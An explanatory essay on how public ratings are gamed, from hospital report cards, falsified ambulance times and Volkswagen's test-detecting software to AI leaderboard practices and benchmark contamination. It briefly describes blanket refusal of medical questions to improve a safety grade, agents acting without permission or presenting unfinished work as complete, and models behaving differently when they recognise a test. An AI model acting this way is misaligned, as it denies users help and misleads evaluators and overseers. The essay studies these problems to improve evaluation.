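In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues looked for this effect in the records of elderly Americans from 1987 to 1994. Earlier studies had followed only patients who had surgery, and surgeons can choose whom they operate on. Dranove and colleagues also followed everyone who went to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they later had surgery. Report cards are very unlikely to affect who has a heart attack, so this group stayed comparable over time.

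The report cards look successful if only bypass patients are counted. Their death rate within a year fell by about one percentage point in New York and Pennsylvania compared with other states. Among all heart attack patients, deaths did not fall and may have risen slightly. Patients who had been in hospital the year before did worst. The share of them who returned to hospital with heart failure rose by about two percentage points, from a base of 9.4%.

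Surgeons were performing bypasses on healthier patients. The patients' average hospital spending in the year before surgery, a rough sign of how ill they were, fell by 7% in the two states between 1990 and 1994 and barely changed elsewhere. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

The report cards did some good. More of the sickest heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which were probably better equipped to treat them, and healthier patients had more operations, which helped them slightly. The data cover at most four years of report cards. Over a longer period, weak surgeons might retire and hospitals might invest in better care. The study is therefore strong evidence of early harm, but little evidence of whether the harm outweighs the benefits in the long run.

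### English star ratings

The English star ratings of 2001 to 2005 depended mainly on whether hospitals met targets for waiting times. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland ran similar health services without star ratings. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that by March 2003 almost nobody in England had been waiting more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of those on the waiting list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

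Statistical comparisons confirm that the English regime reduced long waits. *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) compares England with Scotland and estimates that the regime cut the number of people waiting more than six months by about 20%, and the number waiting 12 months or more by nearly 60%. *Naming and shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compares individual hospitals in England and Wales. It finds that at a typical English hospital, the targets of 18, 15 and 12 months eliminated waits beyond each limit, and the nine-month target cut waits of nine to 12 months by 67%.

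Six of the 12 hospital organisations that got no stars in 2001 lost their chief executives, while Welsh hospitals believed that failure would bring them extra money. The comparison therefore shows the combined effect of targets, publicity and the threat of dismissal, rather than publicity alone, against a system that seemed to reward poor results.

Schools provide a cleaner test of publicity, because Wales stopped publishing league tables of schools' exam results in 2001 while England continued. Bevan and Wilson (2013) examine schools and hospitals together in *Does 'naming and shaming' work for schools and hospitals?* The University of Bristol's policy summary, *The success of 'naming and shaming'*, concludes that league tables improved schools' performance. The effect was no larger where schools faced more competition, which again suggests that reputation mattered more than the loss of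 customers.

#### How hospitals and ambulance services met the targets

Each year, hospitals prioritized patients whose long waits might breach that year's target or the next one, at the expense of people who had waited much less time. Besley and colleagues estimate that the average wait in the first two years would have been up to a month shorter without this change in priorities. The effect had disappeared by the fourth year.

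Other methods were less honest. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Before the star ratings, some managed only 40%. A year after the target began to count toward the stars, even the worst service was close to 70%. But inspectors found evidence that a third of the services had "corrected" their response times. Accurate records would show slightly fewer arrivals with each extra minute. The corrected records showed a spike at eight minutes followed by a sudden drop, as if somebody had changed times between eight and nine minutes to eight minutes or less.

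Emergency departments had to finish dealing with patients within four hours. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of meeting the target. Some also put wheeled stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds to meet a separate limit on waits for admission. Official figures for 2004–05 showed that 96% of patients were dealt with within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a survey said they had been. Some patients may have misremembered, but probably not by enough to explain the 19-point gap.

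In the worst case that Bevan and Hood describe, a hospital's eye clinic met its target for new patients by delaying and cancelling follow-up appointments, which did not count towards the target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. A study of adult intensive care found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of that care.

These cases do not show that the system did more harm than good. Besley and colleagues found little sign of a general decline in English care. Deaths in hospital fell steadily in England during the star ratings but not in Wales. The ratings also included death rates, readmissions and patient surveys, which may have discouraged hospitals from focusing only on waiting times. But nobody systematically audited the reported figures, so the full extent of the gaming is unknown.

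### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grades to post in their windows. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, and one in the 80s earned a B. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. For years this was the standard example of a public grade that prevented illness.

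In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader disputed that restaurant grades had reduced illness in Los Angeles. They used more hospital data and records of illnesses that doctors must report by law. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state shortly before the grades began. When it ended, illness would have fallen faster in Los Angeles than in the rest of the state even without grades.

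Suppose Los Angeles normally has 100 cases a year, the outbreak raises this to 125, and the number then returns to 100. If the rest of California stays at its usual level, the standard calculation would count all of the 20% fall in Los Angeles as an effect of the grades. Ho and colleagues checked for this by pretending that other Southern Californian counties had introduced grades in 1998, and found the same "effect" there even though those counties had changed nothing.

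Inspection scores rose, but the re-analysis does not settle whether kitchens became cleaner. After the grades began, many restaurants scored 90, the minimum for an A, or just above it. Some owners probably fixed one more fault to reach an A. Some inspectors may also have overlooked a fault, because a B now angered owners and lost them business. The people who award a rating can therefore make it less accurate, even if the rated firms do nothing dishonest.

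### Stars and strengthened sides on cars

Crash-test stars give some indication of injury risk in real crashes. *Vehicle Safety Labelling Schemes for Consumers* (Paine, Paine and Truong, 2026) cites studies from several regions in which drivers of five-star cars had about half the risk of serious or fatal injury of drivers of cars with one star or none. Truong works for Global NCAP, which promotes such ratings, so the authors have an interest in this conclusion. Cars with more stars also tend to be newer, and their owners may drive more carefully, which could account for part of the difference. The figure compares only the extremes of the scale, so buyers can't use it to judge how much safer a five-star car is than a four-star one.

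American car buyers mostly have to choose between safety ratings of five stars and four. When the United States government began crash-testing cars for its ratings programme around 1980, it used a speed of 56 km/h, although the law required cars to pass at only 48, and most failed. Of 353 cars from the 2020 model year, 73% had five stars and all the others had four except one, a Ford van, according to Motherboard's *The US Invented Life-Saving Car Safety Ratings. Now They're Useless* (2021). Two cars picked at random from that list would have the same number of stars about 60% of the time.

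High grades are not necessarily a sign of gaming. Manufacturers improved their cars to pass the faster test, which was the test's purpose. But the government had not changed its crash tests for more than a decade, so manufacturers had little left to gain from them and buyers could no longer use them to tell which cars were better.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found a clearer case of designing to the test. In 2012 it introduced a crash test in which only the outer quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier at 64 km/h. Manufacturers strengthened their cars and the ratings improved. In 2016 the institute ran the test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings. Only one would have earned a good rating on the passenger side, and a Toyota RAV4 would have been rated poor.

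It would be unfair to call all of this cheating, because every car on the road has a driver but many have no front passenger. The institute had also encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that got improvements to market sooner. Drivers were safer, but a family that read "good" as a rating of the whole car would have been wrong about the front passenger seat. The institute began to rate the passenger's side separately in 2017.

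### Refrigerators at the threshold, and Volkswagen's software

The economic models predict that firms will improve a product just enough to pass a threshold. Sébastien Houde studied the American refrigerator market in *Bunching with the Stars* (2022). From 2008, a refrigerator had to use at least 20% less electricity than the legal maximum to carry the ENERGY STAR label. If the maximum for a certain size was 500 kilowatt-hours a year, a labelled model could use at most 400. Houde found that manufacturers designed many models to just meet the requirement and charged more for those with the label.

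This crowding is not dishonest either, because a household that buys a refrigerator that uses 400 kilowatt-hours instead of 500 saves a fifth of the electricity.

Volkswagen went much further by fitting cars with software that detected the test. The test enforced a legal limit and did not produce a rating, but the incentive was similar, because a diesel car had to pass it in a laboratory before the company could sell it. During the test, a car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds while nobody turns the steering wheel. Volkswagen's software monitored the steering, speed, running time and air pressure. When these matched a test, the software switched the car's pollution controls fully on. On the road, the car could emit up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. The company had installed the software in about 11 million cars by the time American regulators exposed it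 in September 2015.

Researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in ordinary diesel cars and drove them on public roads. Two Volkswagens emitted many times the legal limit, although they had performed well in the laboratory. This difference led to the discovery of software that lowered emissions during laboratory tests. More laboratory tests would not have exposed it, since the cars would have passed every one.

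### What raters did in reply

Raters have often made the test harder. In England the maximum wait allowed fell from 18 months in 2000 to six months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008, according to OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want*. A hospital can meet one target by reshuffling its patients, but not a limit that keeps falling, which may be why the reshuffling disappeared by the fourth year. Europe's car-safety programme has also kept adding tests. By 2021 it had 21, including some for pedestrians and cyclists, while the American programme had five.

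Harder tests can discourage organisations from doing their best if the rater bases each one's next target on its own last result. Soviet planners set factory targets this way. An economist quoted by Bevan and Hood said that a wise factory director "fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". A director who did better would have faced a higher target the next year. Car raters mostly avoid the problem because they raise the standard for all manufacturers at once. The English health service also set the same limits for every hospital and announced them years ahead.

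Raters can also check the figures that organisations report about themselves. In 2002 England's public spending watchdog made spot checks on waiting lists at 41 hospital organisations. It found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. Bevan and Hood complain that such checks were too rare and suspect that ministers preferred not to look because they also benefited from good figures. They recommend regular audits by a separate office and unannounced visits, during which staff often tell inspectors what they can't see in the statistics.

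They also argue for keeping some details of the assessment uncertain, as with speed cameras, where drivers may know where every camera is but not which ones are on. A rater could publish its standards and methods in advance, choose at random what to check, and reveal the choice afterwards. Hospitals would then have a reason to look after all their patients, because any group might be the one assessed.

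Another defence is to test a product taken from a shop, so that the manufacturer can't supply a specially prepared one. In 2010 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, disclosed that it had submitted 20 fake products to ENERGY STAR under invented company names. ENERGY STAR had approved 15 of them, including a petrol-powered alarm clock. It then began to require tests by accredited laboratories before certification, and yearly checks on a sample of certified models, many of them bought in shops. After the Volkswagen scandal, the European Union added road tests with portable equipment to its laboratory tests.

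### Which conditions hold for AI models

The effect of reputation probably carries over best to AI. Hospitals in Wisconsin acted on a bad public score even though they did not expect to lose patients, so an AI developer might do the same even if its customers never look at safety grades. But the Wisconsin report was the first in its region, ranked the hospitals clearly, and went to people who lived near them. By contrast, a developer that appears on a dozen leaderboards can usually advertise the one where it did well.

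AI models can also avoid difficult cases, as the heart surgeons did. If Larch trains Heron, the imaginary chat model, to refuse every question about medicine, Heron will give fewer dangerous answers. A parent who needs to know a child's dose might then get a worse answer elsewhere. A rater that also scores refusals of harmless questions will detect some of this avoidance. It still won't know what happened to the people whose questions Heron refused, which is the kind of information Dranove and colleagues used to overturn the earlier findings about heart surgery.

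Counting injuries is much harder for AI than for cars or hospitals. A serious crash leaves a police report that identifies the car. If Heron persuades someone to stop taking a medicine, the doctor and the coroner may never learn that a chatbot was involved. Injuries from weapons of mass destruction built with AI help will hopefully always be too rare to provide useful counts. Raters can therefore seldom check whether a better grade comes with less harm. The closest substitute is developers' records of real conversations. Outside researchers would need access to random samples of these records, with names removed, from before and after a rating begins.

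Even with such records, researchers would have few developers to compare. England's star ratings covered about 600 organisations, and Wales had a similar health service without star ratings. AI companies sell the same models almost everywhere, so researchers could not easily find a comparison country without ratings. AI testers also have no equivalent of the physics that lets car testers generalise from one crash to others.

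Buying from a shop works well as a remedy for models that anyone can download, because the rater can keep an exact copy and test it again years later. If a model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can change it overnight or give a known tester's account special treatment. A rater can reduce those risks by repeating part of its test through ordinary paid accounts on unannounced dates. To avoid setting off abuse detection, it would have to spread a small number of requests across many accounts. The developer would give general permission for this without knowing which accounts were involved. If Heron broke the rules in 1% of its answers in the official test and 3% of its answers to these accounts, on the same kinds of prompts, the rater would have good reason to withhold the grade until Larch explained the difference.

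## Experiments on leaderboards: submitting many versions and publishing the best

In 2025, researchers entered two copies of the same AI model under different names on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, and the copies got different scores. Because scores can differ in this way, a developer can benefit from selective submission, which means testing several versions of a model and publishing only the best result.

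### How Arena turns votes into scores

Chatbot Arena began in May 2023 as a university project, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models, which the platform chooses. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The visitor learns the models' names only after voting. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the founders' account of the method, acknowledges support from Google, IBM and Microsoft, which also make models.

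Counting wins would be unfair to a model that met mostly strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that finds the set of scores that best fits all the votes together. If models A and B have scores R_A and R_B, the chance that a voter prefers A is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

With a gap of 100 points, the higher-scoring model's expected share of wins, leaving ties aside, is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 64%. With a gap of 20 points, it is about 53%. If Heron, the imaginary chat model, wins 64% of its votes against a model with 1,200 points, its score is about 1,300. The same share of wins against a model with 1,400 points would give it about 1,500.

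When opponents are equally strong, the standard error of a score is about 347/√n points after n votes. That is 20 points after 300 votes, 11 after 1,000 and just over 6 after 3,000.

### Why the best of ten equal versions scores about 31 points too high

Suppose Larch, Heron's developer, trains ten versions that all have a true score of 1,200 points. Each gets 300 votes, so its measured score has a random error of 20 points. The errors average out to zero, but Larch publishes only the highest score, which is probably above 1,200.

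A single version has a 93.3% chance of scoring below 1,230, which is one and a half standard errors above its true score. The chance that all ten versions score below 1,230 is 0.933 to the tenth power, or about 50%. So about half the time, the best score is more than 30 points too high.

The average works out slightly higher. If F(x) is the chance that one version scores below x, the chance that all ten do is F(x)^10. The expected excess is the area between the two curves:

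∫ [F(x) − F(x)^10] dx ≈ 1.54 × 20 ≈ 31 points

Larch can expect to publish a score of about 1,231 for a model whose true score is 1,200. The next table gives the expected excess for other numbers of equally good versions.

| Versions tested | 300 votes each | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 31 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 40 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 45 | 25 | 14 |

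Extra votes reduce the excess faster than extra versions increase it. Testing 50 versions instead of 10 increases the excess by less than half, while collecting ten times as many votes reduces it by two thirds.

### When the versions really differ

Real versions are rarely equally good. Suppose the true scores of Larch's ten versions also vary, with a standard deviation of 20 points. After 300 votes each, the best measured score should be about 44 points above the average version's true score. Half of that lead is real and half is luck, because true differences and random error contribute equally to the spread of measured scores. After 3,000 votes each, the lead should be about 32 points, of which 29 are real. New votes on the chosen version would remove only the lucky part, and this drop in score is an example of regressional Goodhart.

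A model can have a real lead in votes without being better at what a buyer needs. One version of Heron might be no more accurate than the others but chattier and more flattering. If voters like that, it will score higher, and another 100,000 votes would only confirm its lead.

Arena corrects for some influences on votes that have nothing to do with quality. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes two found in May 2026, in battles that start in the middle of an ordinary chat. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena can measure such biases because it knows where each answer appeared and who made each model. Deciding how much to correct for voters' liking of friendly answers is much harder, since some users reasonably want a friendly chatbot.

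### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) used records of about two million Arena battles to study 243 models from 42 developers. Eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They became suspicious when one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles.

Arena's published data leave out private tests, so the team collected 5,864 battles from the website between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models to identify themselves. This identified 64 private models. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard, Google had 10 and Amazon had 7. Meta had another 16 on the image leaderboard. The team found none from university laboratories. The method is approximate because a model's answer about its maker can be wrong, and some of Arena's own experimental systems gave "ChatGPT" as their answer.

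Private testing was routine. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models. But Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores, so they could not calculate how many points Meta or Google gained by choosing among versions.

#### The simulation

The team instead simulated a family of versions with an average score of 1,200. Their summary reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, but the main text and an appendix report about 50 points from testing 20. These figures conflict, since testing more versions should increase the gain.

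Both figures depend on the assumed spread among versions. Measured scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points for the best of ten versions to gain 100 points, and about 27 for the best of 20 to gain 50. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the spread was arbitrary. Arena's technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* adds that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between versions, and that helping developers find their best version is part of a benchmark's purpose.

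Both objections are fair. If the spread were 27 points and each version had 3,000 votes, about 94% of the gain would persist in new votes. The two sides' estimates of the gain from luck alone are close. For 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each, LMArena estimates about 11 points, and Singh and colleagues get 18 from a shortcut formula that overestimates somewhat. The exact calculation gives 14. The two sides disagree mainly about whether it is fair for a developer to use Arena's voters to choose the version those voters like best.

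In its first public reaction, quoted by The Decoder, LMArena called it "a positive thing" if private tests help models suit millions of people's preferences. That defence is good if every developer has the same opportunity and readers understand that the score measures preference, but weaker if some developers don't know they can test many versions. LMArena points out that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that it had tested nine such models for Cohere in 2025. But several of those were part of the team's own experiment.

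#### Two copies of the same model

In March 2025 the team submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so LMArena replied that the gap was ordinary statistical noise.

LMArena is right about the noise, but selective submission takes advantage of it. A developer who saw both scores and published only the higher one, 1,069, would have moved ahead of four rivals without improving its model.

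The team also submitted two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. If the published margins are the usual 95% intervals, luck alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did prefer one version to the other. These two pairs of models show that publishing the higher-scoring version can change a model's rank, but they are too few to estimate the typical gain.

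### Unequal access to votes and prompts

Developers can also use battles to learn what Arena's voters tend to ask. A company that runs its own model sees every prompt Arena sends to it. If another company hosted the model, the developer had to ask Arena for data and could get only 20% of the battles involving its models.

Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. LMArena put the share of open models at 40.9% and complained that the study understated it. But the study's two open categories add up to 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

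Arena partly controls how often a model appears. On their busiest days, single models from OpenAI and Google appeared in 34% of the battles the team sampled, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka's model. These are peaks from samples of 100 to about 200 battles a day, so they exaggerate the usual difference. LMArena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience.

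Private versions also bring in more data. When Cohere went from one private version to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. The prompts are useful partly because visitors repeat prompts. Of those that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

To test how useful such data are, the team trained three copies of a small model on different data mixtures. Another AI model then judged each copy's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users.

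| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

If human voters had agreed with the judge, the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% would equal about 200 points on Arena's scale. LMArena objects that voters might not agree, since ArenaHard is a fixed test without human votes. The flat MMLU scores suggest that the training did not broadly improve the model's knowledge. But some of the gain on ArenaHard may be useful, because a model trained on people's real questions may answer other people's questions better.

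Arena also retires models, and a retired model's score depends on old battles. By spring 2025, 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, including 80% of proprietary models and nearly 90% of open ones. Arena officially listed only 47 models as retired.

Retiring a model can distort the scores of other models because the Bradley–Terry method assumes that the contest stays the same. Suppose Heron beats an old model mostly on English puzzles, and Arena then retires the old model just as visitors begin to ask more questions in Russian. Those wins still count towards Heron's score, though they are poor evidence of how well it answers in Russian. In a simulation with four models, Singh and colleagues changed the final ranking by retiring one model halfway through such a shift.

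### The Llama 4 episode

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Its announcement, reproduced in *llama 4* by the programmer Simon Willison, gave an Arena score of 1,417 for "an experimental chat version" of its Maverick model. That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison reported the ranking in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, then added a correction when it emerged that the model people could download was different from the one ranked.

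Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles and added the released version to its tests. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the released Maverick ranked 32nd by 12 April, but cautions that many models' scores differed only slightly.

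Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the name. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said in an interview reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

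Selective submission may have played a part, because the 27 private versions that Singh and colleagues found were on Arena just before the release. (The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes the same case without naming Meta.) But if all 27 versions were equally good and each received 3,000 votes, luck would have raised the best score by only about 13 points. The larger problem was probably that the version on Arena was not the one people could download. Voters may really have preferred the experimental Maverick, but more votes on it would not have shown how good the downloadable version was.

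### Arena's rules in 2026

Arena first responded to the criticism with a warning label. Under its May 2025 policy, it marked a score as "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel (LMArena, 2025). The label stayed until the released model had 2,000 new votes. In September 2025 Arena replaced this label with a "preliminary" tag for any model that had been tested anonymously, regardless of how many versions there were. The tag stays until the public version has enough new votes.

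The current rules also address the Llama 4 problem. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* lets a developer show a score shortly before general release only if the developer confirms in writing that the tested and released models are identical. The developer must then release the model within two weeks. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the leaderboard until it can retest it.

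But developers may still test several versions privately without publishing the results. The next table compares the current rules with what Singh and colleagues recommended.

| Recommendation | Arena's rules in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested | Only the developer receives private results |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Several versions allowed, with no fixed limit except Arena's capacity |
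| List all retired models | A public list of models retired from battles |
| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such requirement |
| Choose battles that reduce uncertainty fastest | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), an earlier text from April, had the same policy on private versions. It also let developers choose a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), which the newer rules don't mention. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), which copies Arena's changelog, lists no change to private testing between 4 November and 3 December.

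Labeling a score "preliminary" warns readers but doesn't correct it. Suppose 3,000 early votes put Heron's score 10 points too high, and 2,000 unbiased votes arrive after its release. If Arena pools all the votes, the score is still 6 points too high. Using only the new votes would remove the error caused by choosing the luckiest version. Arena can do this, as it showed in July 2026 when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards from votes cast since July 1.

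In October 2026, Arena also began rating safety with its Alignment Index, which measures how often AI agents act without permission, attribute choices to users who never made them, or present unfinished work as complete. Selective submission would distort this rating too. If a developer tested ten equally reliable versions in 1,000 sessions each, and each truly failed in 2% of sessions, the best-scoring version would appear to fail in only about 1.3%.

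New votes help only if people keep casting them. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) describes a second ranking method, introduced in July, that uses reward models (programs trained to predict users' votes). If a version of Heron happens to benefit from a quirk in such a program, it will probably benefit again in the next test. Fixed sets of questions have a similar weakness, because a version that scores well on them by luck will keep that advantage when it is tested again.

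### The Ladder method

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a way to make repeated submissions to a fixed test less rewarding. They intended it for contests like those on Kaggle, a website where teams predict hidden answers, see their scores, and try again.

An attacker can climb such a leaderboard without knowing anything about the subject. On a test with 4,000 yes-or-no questions, for example, the attacker could submit 400 lists of random answers, keep those that score above 50%, and take their majority vote on each question. Each list kept is only slightly better than chance on the test, but their small advantages add up. The combined list should get about 57% on the test and 50% on any other questions. Blum and Hardt simulated this kind of attack, and the usual scoring method rapidly became less accurate as submissions increased.

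The Ladder reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by more than a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. It rounds each new score to the nearest multiple of the margin. Suppose a rater uses it with a margin of 0.5 percentage points for Heron's violation rate, where lower is better.

| Version | Measured rate | Rate needed for a new score | What Larch sees |
|---|---|---|---|
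| 1 | 3.1% | None | 3.0% |
| 2 | 2.7% | Below 2.5% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 2.4% | Below 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 2.1% | Below 2.0% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 1.8% | Below 2.0% | 2.0% |

Larch never learns that version 2 did slightly better than version 1, or version 4 than version 3, so it cannot combine small lucky gains as the attacker did.

Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder works even if a participant designs each submission in response to all the earlier scores. With k submissions and n test questions, the error under ordinary scoring can grow in proportion to √(k/n), while the Ladder's error grows at most in proportion to the cube root of log(k)/n. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 could therefore make the error under ordinary scoring ten times as large, but raises the limit on the Ladder's error by only about a quarter.

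The margin is hard to choose because one that is too small lets lucky scores through, while one that is too large hides real improvements. In the example, version 2 may really have been safer than version 1. Blum and Hardt also offer a version of the method that calculates the margin automatically, as one standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. They applied it to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest with 200 teams, and the ranking barely changed. This is good evidence that the method does little harm to an honest contest, but weak evidence of its benefits, because the contest had little overfitting to correct.

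The guarantee fails if one participant can pose as several. Larch could open ten accounts, get a separate series of scores from each, and combine what it learned. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test questions needed for a given accuracy rises roughly in proportion to the number of accounts, so a rater would need about ten times as many questions to protect against Larch's ten. Blum and Hardt suggest keeping one record for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, so that the rater doesn't need to know who owns which account.

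The Ladder also doesn't address contamination or tests that measure the wrong property. If voters prefer flattery, a more flattering version of Heron can earn a score that really is higher by the required margin. The method wouldn't have caught the experimental Maverick either, because it checks whether a new score is convincingly better, not whether the developer releases the model that earned it.

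## Comparisons of behaviour on and off the test

An accurate leaderboard score can still mislead, because the model may do worse on questions it hasn't seen or behave differently with real users. Researchers look for such gaps by measuring the same model under two conditions. They compare old questions with new ones, honest solutions with ones that exploit the scoring, and situations a model recognises as tests with ones it takes for real use.

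### Old questions and fresh ones

One way to detect contamination is to write new questions that are as hard as the old ones and see whether models score lower on them. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this for GSM8K, a public benchmark of school arithmetic problems. They wrote more than a thousand new problems, called GSM1k, and gave both sets to the same models. Some models did worse on the new problems, but the best models of the time did about equally well on both.

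The comparison works only if the new questions are as hard as the old ones. Suppose Heron, the imaginary chat model, scores 90% on the old questions and 80% on the new ones, while an older model, trained before either set existed, scores 84% and 80%. The older model's four-point drop suggests that the new questions are probably harder. Difficulty would then explain about four of the ten points Heron lost, and contamination about six. *Test of Time* (2025) describes another design, which compares a model's scores on questions published before and after its training data ends. This design has the same weakness, because the later questions may be harder.

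Researchers can also search training text for the test questions. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched one large collection of web text and found 27.7% of the questions in MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Such a search shows that a model could have learned the answers, but not how much its score rose as a result.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found that 13.8% of 513 sampled MMLU questions were contaminated, and estimated that this raised accuracy by 3 to 5.4 percentage points, depending on the category. It also tested six models on 100 questions reworded to refer to their subject indirectly. Accuracy fell by an average of 7 points, and by almost 20 in law and ethics. Indirect wording is harder to follow even for someone who has never seen the original, which may be why the drop was larger than the estimated effect of contamination.

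The newest retests suggest that the problem is getting worse for some models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) gave two agents 89 programming tasks, then the same tasks with altered requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. The alterations may also have made the tasks harder, but the study can't show how much this contributed to the drops, because it had no comparison model that had never seen the originals.

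The same paper has much stronger evidence about base models, which have had only their initial training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions in the test, in order, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and 80% of GSM8K. In one HumanEval problem, it copied a spelling mistake from the original solution.

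The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The adjustment moved ERNIE from first place to last, but adjusted scores can understate or overstate a model's true ability. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100% to under 4%, and it could surely have solved more of those problems without having seen them. The adjustment also counted only exact copies, so a model that had learned a question without memorising every word would keep its credit.

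Baidu could have collected the tests by accident, so none of this shows that it intended to cheat. The effect on a published rating is the same either way. As the table shows, contamination raises some scores more than others, so a buyer can't correct for it by subtracting the same number of points from every model's score.

### Why OpenAI retired SWE-bench Verified

In SWE-bench, a model tries to fix bugs and make changes that people requested in open-source software, and each project's own tests check the result. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset from which people had removed broken and unclear tasks. It became the standard measure of programming ability, and companies used it to choose products. OpenAI retired it on 23 February 2026.

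*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) summarises OpenAI's three reasons. Some tests were too narrow and rejected correct fixes over a detail the task never mentioned, such as the name of a helper function. Others checked for behaviour the task hadn't asked for. The tasks and their solutions had also been public for so long that a high score might reflect memory.

These faults make each other worse. If a test accepts only one function name, a good programmer who has never seen the official solution will probably fail it, while a model that remembers the solution will pass. Once the better models have solved nearly all the fair tasks, their ranking depends on the unfair ones, where models that remember the solutions have an advantage.

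OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as the replacement. The best score on its public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI audited that part, with five engineers reviewing each suspect task. It concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. If 30% were broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have earned at least 10 percentage points of its score on broken tasks. It may have memorised the solutions, or some of the broken tests may have accepted poor work.

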